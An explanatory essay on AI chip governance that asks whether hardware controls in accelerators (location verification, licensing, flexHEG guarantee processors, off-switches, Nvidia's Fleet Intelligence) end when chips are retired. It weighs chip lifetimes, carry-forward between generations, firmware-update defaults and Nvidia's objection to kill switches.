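# Whether replacing AI accelerators ends the controls built into them

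## Chip controls, chip generations and the meaning of a sunset

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic that training and running AI models require. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Data centers hold thousands of them, and their owners replace them after some years because newer chips do more work for the same electricity or the old ones fail. A chip control is a mechanism in or around an accelerator that verifies, reports or restricts where the chip runs or what people do with it. Researchers have proposed such controls mainly to enforce export rules and check compliance with agreements about AI development.

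When a chip is scrapped, a control built into it may end too, without anyone having decided to end it. Such an ending is called a natural sunset. The term comes from law, where a sunset clause ends a statute on a date set by its drafters. A natural sunset has no set date and would happen through ordinary purchasing. The opposing view is that controls outlast the chips, partly because old chips stay in use and partly because of carry-forward, the inclusion of a feature of one chip generation in the next.

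### Nvidia's generations

A generation is a family of accelerators that share one architecture, meaning the basic design of the processor. Nvidia has released these for data centers since 2017:

| Generation | Main data-center chip | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | 2017 |
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 |
| Hopper | H100 | 2022 |
| Blackwell | B200 | 2024 |
| Rubin | Rubin GPU, sold with the Vera processor as "Vera Rubin" | 2026 |

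Nvidia released a new architecture about every two years from Ampere to Blackwell, according to the dates in TweakTown's *NVIDIA will now release new GPU architecture every year*. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced what the company's account of the speech calls a "one-year rhythm". King and Savov (2024) reported that Nvidia planned to upgrade its accelerators every year, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026.

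Nvidia releases new products yearly, but Blackwell Ultra belongs to the Blackwell family, so the step from one architecture to the next, Blackwell to Rubin, still took about two years. A refreshed chip on the same architecture would normally keep its predecessor's security hardware, whereas a new architecture gives designers a chance to add, change or drop it. The schedule can also slip. Suppliers expected Rubin production to climb from the third quarter of 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). In July Nvidia said that its roadmap was intact, and Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address rumors that Kyber, a later rack design, had moved from 2027 to 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

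### What a chip control can do

Most designs start from a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its identity keys and checks its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) at start-up. The chip can use those keys to produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. An outsider who trusts the keys can trust the statement without trusting the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several controls that build on this.

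Location verification estimates where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places. Each server sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a private key, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, and replies to several servers narrow down its position. An owner who slows the replies only makes the position less certain, which a regulator can treat as grounds for suspicion. The scheme fails if the owner can read the key and copy it to a chip somewhere else.

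Usage reporting covers claims such as how much computation a training run used or which data went into it. The chip, or a protected area within it, measures the work and signs the result, so an auditor can check the claim without seeing the model.

A licence requirement has three parts: a signed licence file that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that counts that work (in clock cycles, for instance), and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Each licence names one chip and carries a rising serial number, so the owner cannot copy it to a second chip or use it twice. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one such design, from the research organization RAND, in which an unlicensed GPU would fall to 1% of its normal performance.

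Other controls would block particular workloads. Frontier training needs many accelerators with fast connections between them, so a control could limit each chip's fast connections to a fixed group of chips or to a maximum number of others. A more complex control would stop a training run once it passed a set amount of computation.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, combines most of these functions in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can read all data and instructions passing in and out, sign claims about them and enforce any rules in its firmware. If someone breaches the enclosure, a separate circuit erases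 the secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner alone or a quorum of states could change the rules. The guarantee processor could require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, to keep every device current, and block the accelerator if an update doesn't arrive.

### Deployed and proposed controls

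Accelerators now in data centers carry controls that verify and report. Controls that would restrict what the owner may compute are still proposals.

The hardware these controls would build on is fairly old by industry standards. According to Ansari's summary, the H100 of 2022 already has identity keys fused into it at manufacture, a start-up check that rejects unsigned firmware, and the ability to issue attestations. Nvidia offers these features as part of confidential computing, which protects customers' data on shared machines, so their availability for governance proposals is more or less accidental.

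The deployed system closest to a government's purposes is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service. When Nvidia described it in December 2025, it was optional software that customers installed themselves, and it could read data from the chips but not change their settings. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. In the version Nvidia later released to all customers, a program on the host computer collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to an Nvidia server, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

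On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence, until then optional, for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out accelerators) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the announcement followed new federal rules on remote access to chips and came amid scrutiny of China's access to Nvidia hardware. The service covers a little over 100,000 GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest data centers then under construction would each house hundreds of thousands, so the service currently covers fewer GPUs than one such site would hold.

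None of this stops a chip from running. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Software-based location checks were rated near-term, while on-chip metering, hardware off-switches and flexHEG verification still required research and development, and chip-level limits on networking were speculative. Licensing has one commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of Intel's server processors. It is a weak test because Intel's customers have far less reason to attack the lock with laboratory equipment than a state that wants unrestricted computing power. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), designers of commercial on-chip security do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker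 who has the hardware in hand.

### How a control ends

A control can end because a law expires, because someone switches the control off, or because the chips that contain it are retired. These are easy to confuse, but what remains afterward differs in each case.

When a law lapses, the legal duty ends but the hardware does not change. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Neither the order nor its revocation changed any chips. A bill now before the US Congress would require a feature in the chips themselves. If such a requirement expired, chips already sold would keep the feature, and the manufacturer could choose whether to keep building it into new ones.

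Whoever has power over a control can switch it off. The holders of the update keys could send flexHEG devices firmware with no rules in it. A Fleet Intelligence customer who is under no obligation to keep the monitoring program can remove it, and Nvidia could close the service. The hardware remains in all these cases, so the control can be turned on again later. If the responsible body instead stops acting, for example because it has lost its budget, the result depends on the design. If Nvidia's servers shut down, the monitored GPUs would keep running unmonitored, but a chip that needs a fresh licence or a firmware update every three months would stop or slow down.

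Chips are retired without anyone acting on the controls built into them. Suppose a data center has 1,000 accelerators, all with location verification, and replaces 250 of them each year. After four years, none of the original chips is left. If the new chips also have location verification, all 1,000 accelerators are still under the control, and if they lack it, none is. The purchasing manager does the same thing in both cases, so whether the control continues by default depends on the design of the next generation. The pace of replacement determines only how soon that design takes over.

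Replacement removes chips with and without controls alike, so whether it ends controls depends on what the new chips contain. O'Gara and colleagues worry about the stock of chips without controls, which grows while controls are being developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely enough, and quotes an earlier paper by James Petrie on the time needed "for new AI accelerators to displace older ones". Both the estimate and the quotation are about introducing controls, but slow displacement would also delay their disappearance.

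A control needs both hardware and something that uses it, so a new chip can contain the hardware without the control operating. CNAS proposes to mandate the security features first and observes that they "need not be used immediately". A new generation could likewise include a root of trust while nobody writes the firmware, issues the licences or runs the servers that the old control relied on. The Fleet Intelligence service, for example, monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin, although Hopper's hardware can produce attestations. An operator who replaces Hopper H100s with Rubin chips would therefore gain a check rather than lose one.

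A firmware update can give an old flexHEG device a new rule, but it cannot add a guarantee processor to an accelerator that shipped without one. Software on the host computer depends less on any one chip and can carry over from one chip generation to the next if its maker supports both.

A chip designer's decision to leave out a security block is a borderline case. If the designer meant to remove the control, the control ended by decision, and replacing the old chips only carried that decision out. If the designer wanted the space for more arithmetic units and did not consider the control, its end is fully a natural sunset. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which happened.

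### Three lifetimes of one chip

When a chip "leaves service" depends on which lifetime is meant. In an example with invented round figures, a cloud company buys an H100 in 2023.

The company pays $30,000 for the chip and records the cost as an expense of $5,000 a year until 2029. This six-year period is the chip's accounting life, and six years is a common choice among large cloud companies. Management estimates the accounting life near the start and can revise it later. The end of the accounting life has no effect on the chip itself.

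By 2027 the H100 still earns more in rent than it costs to run. But the building has no spare electrical capacity, and a newer chip would earn enough extra from the same power to cover its own price, so the company removes the H100. Its economic life, the period when running it paid better than switching it off or replacing it, was four years for this owner. The company still has $10,000 of the chip's cost on its books, so it records a $4,000 loss when it sells the chip for $6,000.

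The buyer has cheap electricity and empty racks, and runs the chip until it fails in 2031. Its service life, the total time a chip spends in use under all its owners, is eight years.

Accounting life depends on a forecast and accounting rules. Economic life depends on rents, electricity prices and the quality of newer chips, so it can differ between owners of identical hardware and change within months. Service life depends on physical wear and on whether anyone still finds the chip worth running. A control inside the H100 can last no longer than the chip's service life. The monitoring program that the first owner installed on the host computer may well have ended in 2027, unless the buyer installed it too.

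## The case that replacement ends controls by default

A control inside an accelerator cannot outlast the chip, so it may be temporary whether or not anyone intended that. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every accelerator leaves service within a bounded time.
2. A control fixed in an accelerator's hardware leaves service with it.
3. A new accelerator has the control only if someone designs it, pays for it and keeps it in the design.
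4. Therefore a control lasts only if someone decides in its favor again in each generation.

No single author makes this argument in full. Its parts come mostly from researchers who want chip controls and mention replacement as a source of delay or a weakness in their own proposals. The full argument is an inference from their work that combines these points and treats the weakness as a possible safeguard.

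### Support for the premises

Accelerators eventually leave service, but estimates of when differ. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), puts their useful life at one to three years, compared with the six years common in cloud companies' accounts. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects chips without controls to keep running for years after controls become mandatory on new chips.

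*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), for example, proposes an off-switch tied completely to one chip. The design builds a form of offline licensing into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the accelerator. Each block performs a minor but necessary operation, such as routing data left or right, and stops when its licence is used up. For each renewal, the block generates a random number, and an outside authorizer signs a licence valid only for that number. The key that checks the signatures is part of the circuit, so nobody can change it after manufacture or move it to another chip.

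Someone would have to build all this into the next chip as well. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's area, but they could complicate the chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. Operators of data centers with no internet connection might also object to sending out the roughly 10 kilobytes of data that licensing requires. Other designs also have drawbacks. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a tamper-proof enclosure could keep engineers from repairing a faulty chip, and that even rare false alarms would be a nuisance in a cluster of thousands.

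Designers have little commercial reason to bear these costs. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), chip companies rush to release products before their competitors and typically compromise on security testing as a result, and buyers can't easily judge the outcome. CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department reward designers for the work with commitments on future access to export markets, which would be unnecessary if they were likely to do it anyway.

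### Exit through new production

The closest published version of this argument concerns treaties. In one arrangement, flexHEGs would enforce rules that states could change only by jointly signing firmware updates. A powerful state could not leave immediately, because its chips would keep enforcing the rules. But Petrie and colleagues concede that states able to make chips could leave gradually by resuming production of chips without flexHEGs, so the agreement "could not bind all participants permanently". Aarne and Petrie make the same point and add that a gradual exit would give other states a chance to react. They also expect states to keep renegotiating which chips need flexHEGs, since no mechanism would stop a country with its own chip production from leaving them out. This comes close to concluding that each generation of chips needs a new decision about controls.

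The exit described in the flexHEG papers differs from a natural sunset because it is deliberate and does not depend on old chips leaving service. If a state has 100,000 flexHEG accelerators and manufactures 20,000 without the device, it can run forbidden work on the 20,000 immediately, while the 100,000 still enforce the rules. Retiring the old chips only makes the exit complete. In a natural sunset, chips without the control also replace chips with it, but this happens because nobody asked for the feature. So the flexHEG papers strongly support the claim that installed chips cannot force new ones to carry a control, but they offer no evidence that designers would omit one through neglect.

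Whether a state would use the exit on purpose depends on what it expects to gain. Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers and set the value of staying in the agreement at 1. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, p the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to leave wins the race if there is no catastrophe. Losing counts as zero, and so does catastrophe. Leaving then pays only if

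W × (1 − p) × q > 1.

With their example values of W = 1.5 and p = 10%, q would have to exceed about 74% for a state to leave. They built the model for secret violations, where the first state to leave might gain a long lead. New production would be slower and harder to hide. Barnett (2026) judges in *The Closing Window* that it is considerably easier to track than chips already sold, because a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. If early warning kept q near 50%, leaving would be worth only about 0.68 and the state would stay. But the result is sensitive to guessed values. If winning is worth 2 rather than 1.5, the threshold for q falls to about 56%. The model also covers only states that weigh the choice, so it doesn't apply to a feature that disappears because nobody thought about it.

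### Who can leave a control out

A designer can omit a control from its next chip unless a state with power over the supply chain requires it. Gomes describes frontier chips as essentially dependent on Nvidia for design and on Taiwan's TSMC for manufacture. Barnett adds that only a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that production requires. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the states that host production form a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which they could require features such as location verification and networking limits.

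A single state would find it harder to exit on its own than the phrase "states capable of chip production" suggests. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips. The United States is home to Nvidia, for instance, but it would need Taiwan and other partners to cooperate, and they could object to a chip without the control. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that states could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no country or bloc could produce chips independently. That would make controls harder to remove, including bad ones. But the trend may be toward independent production. Ansari warns that concentrated manufacturing is coming to an end, and as production spreads, more states will be able to exit.

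Buyers have no comparable power. A cloud company in Brazil that objects to a control cannot order the same chip without it. It can keep its old chips or look for another designer, if one sells a comparable product. A government without chip production is in the same position, whether it wants the control removed or kept. If the designer dropped location verification, a regulator that relied on it would lose it as the old chips left service. Most countries are in this position. Gomes cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, 30 of them with GPUs, and far fewer can manufacture advanced chips.

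### Correction by omission

The argument is strongest when the control is a bad one. Engineers try to make chip controls hard to remove, and if they succeed, mistaken and abused controls would be hard to remove along with useful ones. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse".

Some faults would be very hard to repair in chips already sold. If every major state must sign changes to the flexHEG rules, any one of them can block the repeal of a rule that turns out to be harmful. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly finds a way around the devices and then withholds its signature, so its rivals stay bound by rules it no longer obeys. In the off-switch design, someone who stole the authorizer's private key could license any chip that relies on it. If every copy of that key were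 lost, those chips would permanently stop working. Petrie recommends backups and separate keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage, but the keys in existing chips still couldn't be replaced.

A new generation of accelerators can have new keys, better rules or no control at all, and making that change doesn't require a majority vote for repeal or the agreement of every state. People who want the control to continue have to make their case again to a designer who would save effort by leaving it out.

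This remedy is slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips with stronger security would take two to five years to introduce, including the time they need to spread through the stock. Leaving a feature out takes less development than adding one, but the old chips would leave service no faster. The remedy also depends on chipmakers' interests. If the chip designers' own government is abusing a control, for example by refusing licences to foreign competitors of its companies, it can require the feature again. Omission is therefore a better remedy for obsolete or forgotten controls than for abuse by a chip-producing state, and it would remove a useful control just as easily.

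### Comparison with a sunset clause

Sunset clauses in law also put the burden of acting on those who want a rule to continue. The US ban on many semi-automatic rifles ended in September 2004 because the 1994 act that created it had a ten-year limit and Congress did not renew it. A chip control without any legal mandate differs in several ways:

| | Law with a sunset clause | Control built into chips |
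|---|---|---|
| When it ends if nobody acts | On a date set in the law | When owners have retired the last chips that carry it |
| Who must act for it to continue | The legislature | Chip designers |
| How it ends | For everyone at once | Owner by owner, at the pace of purchases |
| How outsiders find out | The date and any vote are public | They examine the new chips or the designer's documents |

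The most important difference is that an expiring law has a known deadline, so its supporters and opponents can prepare. Designers decide what a chip will include long before anyone can buy it, usually in private, and no deadline prompts a debate. People who relied on the control may learn that it is gone only when the new chip goes on sale.

A control that is missing entirely is at least easy to detect by then, since the new chip cannot produce the signed statements that the old one did. A control that is present but weakened is much harder to spot. Aarne and Petrie propose extensively testing about one in every thousand finished flexHEG devices. At that rate, if 1,000 devices had been compromised, inspectors would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one of them.

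Engineers could build something closer to a real sunset clause. In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, an owner places a device under a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot withdraw it early. The rules then lapse unless the owner renews them. Participants could promise to renew some time before the deadline, so that the others would have warning if one refused. This arrangement has a known end date and a known decision-maker, unlike a natural sunset.

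Compulsory firmware updates have the opposite default. If states fail to agree on the next update, the control stays in place and the chip either stops working or falls back on a restrictive minimum set of permitted uses. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the states extend the existing firmware's life, so that a failed negotiation would not stop everyone's machines.

### Testing the logic

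The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but it concerns only what a control needs to continue. Designers may choose to keep the control in every new accelerator, in which case it never ends.

The premise about service life is empirical. Chips surely have some limit, but the argument's practical importance depends on how long they last. A mistaken control could be gone soon after designers drop it if chips last three years, but it could outlast the problem it was meant to address by a long time if some chips run for fifteen.

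When a hardware control is part of the chip's circuit, replacing the chip removes the control almost by definition. Monitoring software on the host computer does not leave with the chip. Some designs fall in between. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early systems could use a custom network card to govern a whole server or a small group of servers, and such a card could in principle stay in place while the accelerators behind it are replaced.

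The premise that new chips lack a control unless someone adds it is also empirical, and it is the weakest of the three. Most of the evidence for it concerns how hard it is to introduce a control, but designers would not have to repeat all of that work for every generation. Petrie observes that modern chips already contain many ready-made circuit designs from outside suppliers. A company that reuses the security block from its last chip keeps the control unless it decides to remove it. A law requiring the control in every new chip would similarly preserve it until someone repealed or broke the law.

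## The case that controls outlast the chips that carry them

Although a circuit leaves service with the accelerator that contains it, the control may continue because old accelerators stay in use for a long time, designers reuse features from one generation in the next, or much of the control was never in the accelerator.

Keeping a chip in service for longer doesn't make its controls outlast it, but it can delay their end so long that it hardly matters. Inheritance would be a stronger argument, because replacing chips wouldn't end a control that reused circuits or a legal mandate put in every new generation. Both arguments depend on evidence about what owners, designers and lawmakers do. Where the parts of a control are located is an engineering question, and the answer varies by design.

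### What leaves with the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, go through the places where a flexHEG could sit. This is the technical part of the flexHEG series. The same two researchers, with Aarne's name first, wrote the part on international security. They were interested in how soon each version could reach data centers, but their descriptions also show which parts would stay behind when an owner changes accelerators:

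| Part of the control | When the owner replaces the accelerator | What the control then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | It goes | A new chip with the same feature |
| Retrofitted module in the server | It stays if the server stays | A new chip that fits the server and lets the module read its data |
| Firmware on the accelerator | That copy goes | A version that the maker has adapted and signed for the new chip |
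| Software on the host computer | It stays | A new chip whose signed evidence the software can read |
| Network card | It stays unless the owner upgrades it too | Enough speed for the new chip |
| Enclosure around one chip | It goes | A new enclosure |
| Enclosure around a tray, rack or building | It stays | A supervised way to open and reseal it |

Integrated hardware puts the guarantee processor on the main chip or on the accelerator's circuit board. A processor on the main chip is hard to attack because an intruder cannot easily alter signals that never leave the silicon. Integration also prevents anyone in the supply chain from diverting finished accelerators before the control is installed. But replacing the accelerator removes the processor too. Integration is also slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that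 the previous generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new one's launch. Together, these periods total 3.7 to 7.9 years, so they also look for parts that someone could add to chips already in service.

A retrofitted part could be a card in one of the server's spare expansion slots, from which it might read the accelerator's memory directly. It could also replace the server's control module, a small plug-in board that monitors the machine and that operators can already change without changing the motherboard. However, an attacker can more easily separate a retrofitted part from the accelerator, and someone could feed the control module false readings because it isn't on the main data path. Gomes also expects retrofits to provide only part of what a full flexHEG would. Still, retrofitting can add controls to chips already in use. Aarne and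 Petrie suggest a census of existing data-center chips, after which the authorities would recall some fraction of them and add flexHEG capabilities. They think recalling consumer graphics cards would be impractical.

Replacing a component removes the firmware installed on it. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which manage the rest of the chip and can reach its memory controllers. With Nvidia's help, a firmware update might turn these into a guarantee processor without new hardware. Scrapping the GPU would destroy that copy of the firmware, but Nvidia would still have the source code, and adapting it for the next chip should take less work than designing a new circuit. Firmware on a network card would keep running after the accelerator was replaced, though it might need adjusting to read the new chip's data.

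Software on the host computer also survives a chip replacement, but the evidence it produces may not. The company EQTY Lab is developing a system in which keys inside both the server's ordinary processor (CPU) and its GPU sign a record of the software used to train a model. If a new GPU lacked a suitable key, only the CPU would sign the record. Support can also lag behind new hardware. In April 2025, Nvidia's early version of confidential computing worked with AMD and Intel CPUs but not with Nvidia's own Grace CPU, which accompanies Blackwell chips in its large racks. Software of this kind can only verify compliance, not enforce it, because an owner who wants to break the rules can run different software.

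Petrie and Aarne find the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. It connects the accelerators in a server to the rest of the data center, so a guarantee processor on the card would sit on a path that data must take between them. They call such a component an interlock. It can treat the accelerator as a black box, which makes it easier to use with a new chip design. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. But accelerators in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, a separate and faster connection that does not pass through the card. An H100's NVLink carries about 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 for its route to the wider network.

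An interlock also has to keep up with network traffic, so owners who buy faster accelerators may want faster cards too, whereas a passive sensor such as a power meter could stay in place for longer. Separate replacement is even less likely in the newest systems. Nvidia's GB200 unit combines two Blackwell GPUs, a CPU and two network cards, and an operator who buys its successor will probably replace them all together. The card is therefore more likely to outlast the accelerator in older servers with separate parts than in these systems.

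An enclosure can be as small as one chip or as large as a data center. Larger ones are quicker to design and depend less on any particular accelerator, but they hold more parts that can fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Sealed trays would therefore need spare accelerators inside them, or a maintenance procedure that an attacker could not use as cover for tampering.

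For a building, the "enclosure" is its fences, gates and cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave as highly feasible within two years, and cites inspections under the START nuclear arms treaty as a precedent. Cameras inside would show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies chips. Replacing the accelerators would leave this layer in place, and inspectors would see the replacement happen.

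### What was never on the chip

Even the off-switch that Petrie proposes to spread through an entire accelerator depends on private keys that the authorizer keeps elsewhere. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, also separates authorization from the chip. People decide slowly, away from the device, whether to sign the next licence, and the chip then measures its own use without contacting anyone. Authority lies with whoever holds the signing key. The same authorizer can govern the next generation of chips from the first day, but only if those chips contain the public key that checks the signatures.

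Registries also survive replacement. Aarne and Petrie would register flexHEG devices, powerful chips without flexHEGs, data centers, chip factories and chipmaking machines, and send inspectors to randomly chosen sites. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction. When an owner retired an accelerator, its entry would close, but the owner would have to register its replacement, and the registry would show whether the new chip carried the control. A designer could still leave the control out, but regulators would find out as the new chips arrived and could count the ones without it.

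*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how states use thousands of AI chips. Only one is built into the chip. Two use devices attached to the chips, such as network taps and power meters, and three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. In their framework, a full version of any one of the six could verify compliance by itself.

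A whistleblower can report a forbidden training run on any generation of hardware. A power meter also stays in place, though analysts would have to recalculate how much power a given job should draw on the new chips. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three personnel methods works, because that depends on such things as how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. They also expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research advances.

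Legal duties bind a chip's owner, so a company that must report its large training runs still has to report them after it changes accelerators. According to Ansari, most controls that are feasible today rely on either monitoring or this kind of administration. Licensing, for instance, can be deployed now as a reporting duty, but not yet in hardware. So the controls available soonest are also the ones that chip replacement affects least. But a company's report is weaker evidence than a signed measurement. If the new accelerators cannot produce that measurement, regulators have to rely more on the company's word.

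### A server with new accelerators

In a hypothetical example, a server has eight accelerators in a tray-sized enclosure, and its network card serves as the guarantee processor. The card's firmware limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations. After four years the owner replaces all eight accelerators with chips that are three times as fast and have no controls of their own, but keeps the enclosure and the card.

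The owner can't open the tray without authorization, because the tamper sensors would erase the card's keys. An inspector has to authorize the opening, watch the technician exchange the chips, reseal the tray and test it. The registry then replaces the eight old serial numbers with eight new ones. The card still has its identity key, its rules and the public keys it uses to check updates, so the limit of 10²⁶ operations applies to the new chips even though all the original ones are gone.

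The control has also become weaker. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor that can redo the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main processing units, about 0.5% of the total, to check that the accelerator did what its owner declared. If the card could recheck 0.5% of the old accelerators' work, it can recheck only about 0.17% of the new ones'. Unlike the old chips, the new ones cannot sign statements about their own identity, so the inspector's seal is the main evidence that the registered chips are still inside. If the card had limited hours of use instead of operations, the same rule would now allow three times as much computing.

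The control lasts only as long as the network card. If the owner later replaces that card with an ordinary one for more speed, the control ends, even though the enclosure and accelerators stay.

### When the updates stop

An owner who dislikes a new flexHEG rule could decline to install it. But Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update every three months, and the guarantee processor would block the accelerator if no update arrived.

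In the version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each update states its own lifetime and a clock in the device counts it down. When the time runs out and no properly signed successor has arrived, the device locks. The first updates might last only a month so that engineers could fix faults quickly, and later ones could last longer. Petrie and Aarne describe a variant that uses licences. Each licence has an expiry date and names the oldest firmware version still allowed, so the accelerator runs only if

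current time < expiry date, and installed version ≥ minimum version.

The device accepts a firmware update only if it has valid signatures from enough of the authorized parties, for example three out of five. Licences and updates can arrive by any route, including a hand-carried storage drive, so the accelerator needs no internet connection.

An old accelerator under such a rule works only while someone keeps signing updates for it. Suppose a device enters service in 2027 and few of its kind remain by 2034. Testing each new version costs money, so the signing body drops the model. If the last update had a three-month lifetime, every remaining device would lock within three months, including those still earning their owners money. An unsupported phone usually keeps working without new security fixes, but this accelerator would stop, so ending support would end the chip's use as well as the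 control.

Retiring a chip ordinarily ends its control, but when a chip needs new signatures to keep running, the control can force the chip's retirement. This could shorten service lives, especially for second-hand buyers who depend on signatures from a body they've never dealt with. A regulator might welcome this, since old hardware would not stay in use outside the current rules. An owner would see that somebody else can retire the machine by not issuing signatures.

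The signers could avoid this outcome by extending the current version's life, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. But if an extension needs a majority and there are only three signers, two could withhold their approval until the third made concessions. Because each update sets its own lifetime, the signers could also issue a last update that is valid for twenty years, which would keep the old rules in force, along with any faults in them. Or the last update could contain no rules, which would release the chip.

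A device might instead fall back on a baseline ruleset, a small set of uses that nobody can revoke, such as running approved models or working in a small cluster. That would keep old chips partly useful, but engineers couldn't reliably repair a security flaw in the baseline later. All of these options require somebody to act before the signing body disappears, or the designers to plan for its disappearance from the start. Otherwise, the devices lock.

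Petrie's off-switch would react faster. Each security block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after the authorizer closed down, an accelerator would run only until it used up its allowance or lost power. One variant of the block also has a fixed supply of licences, because it records each one by permanently changing one bit of memory. Petrie calculates that 2,000 bits would cover daily licences for five years. At that rate, they would run out after about five and a half years, and a chip that depended on those blocks would then stop, even if the hardware was sound and the authorizer was willing to sign more licences.

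### Nvidia's objection and the reply

Nvidia, the largest designer of accelerators, rejects built-in switches of this kind. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., explained why in an August 2025 blog post. China's regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its argument was more general.

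In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. Reber said such features would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", damage digital infrastructure around the world and undermine trust in American technology. Reber argued that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can disable a system, and that a kill switch creates such a weakness. Reber pointed to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and industry worked together to eliminate, and argued that the law rightly expects companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them.

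Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It was meant to provide strong encryption while letting the government decrypt communications with stored keys. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and users trusted it less because the government had access. Reber also rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function, because that is optional software the user controls. Nvidia supports diagnostic and monitoring software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent. He argued that a hardwired kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

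Nvidia objects to a hardware switch partly because it is permanent, in that the user cannot remove it. Eventually replacing the chip is little comfort to someone who owns it now. The objection is strongest against an off-switch that one party can authorize and weaker against a design that needs signatures from several parties, although stolen keys or a flaw in the shared firmware could still affect every device.

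The flexHEG researchers reply that a control need not include an off switch. Petrie and colleagues argue that devices set up only for verification "would not give states any coercive power that they did not already have". The owner could run any workload. A government could ask for proof of what the chip had done, but the owner would know what the proof contained and could refuse. Any penalty for refusing would come from ordinary law or diplomacy, not from the chip. Petrie and Aarne note that an enclosure for this purpose only has to reveal tampering and need not disable anything.

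This reply answers the complaint about kill switches better than the complaint about new vulnerabilities. A guarantee processor that can read an accelerator's data gives attackers another target, even if it never blocks a calculation. To address this, the researchers propose an open design that outsiders can inspect and physical checks on randomly chosen chips. Hardware that creates "no new coercive power" may also make existing power easier to use, and Aarne and Petrie concede that flexHEGs could make some reporting requirements easier to impose. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. An interlock is such a tool, because it sits on the data path and could start blocking work after a firmware update. The reply is therefore most convincing for hardware that has no means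 of stopping the accelerator.

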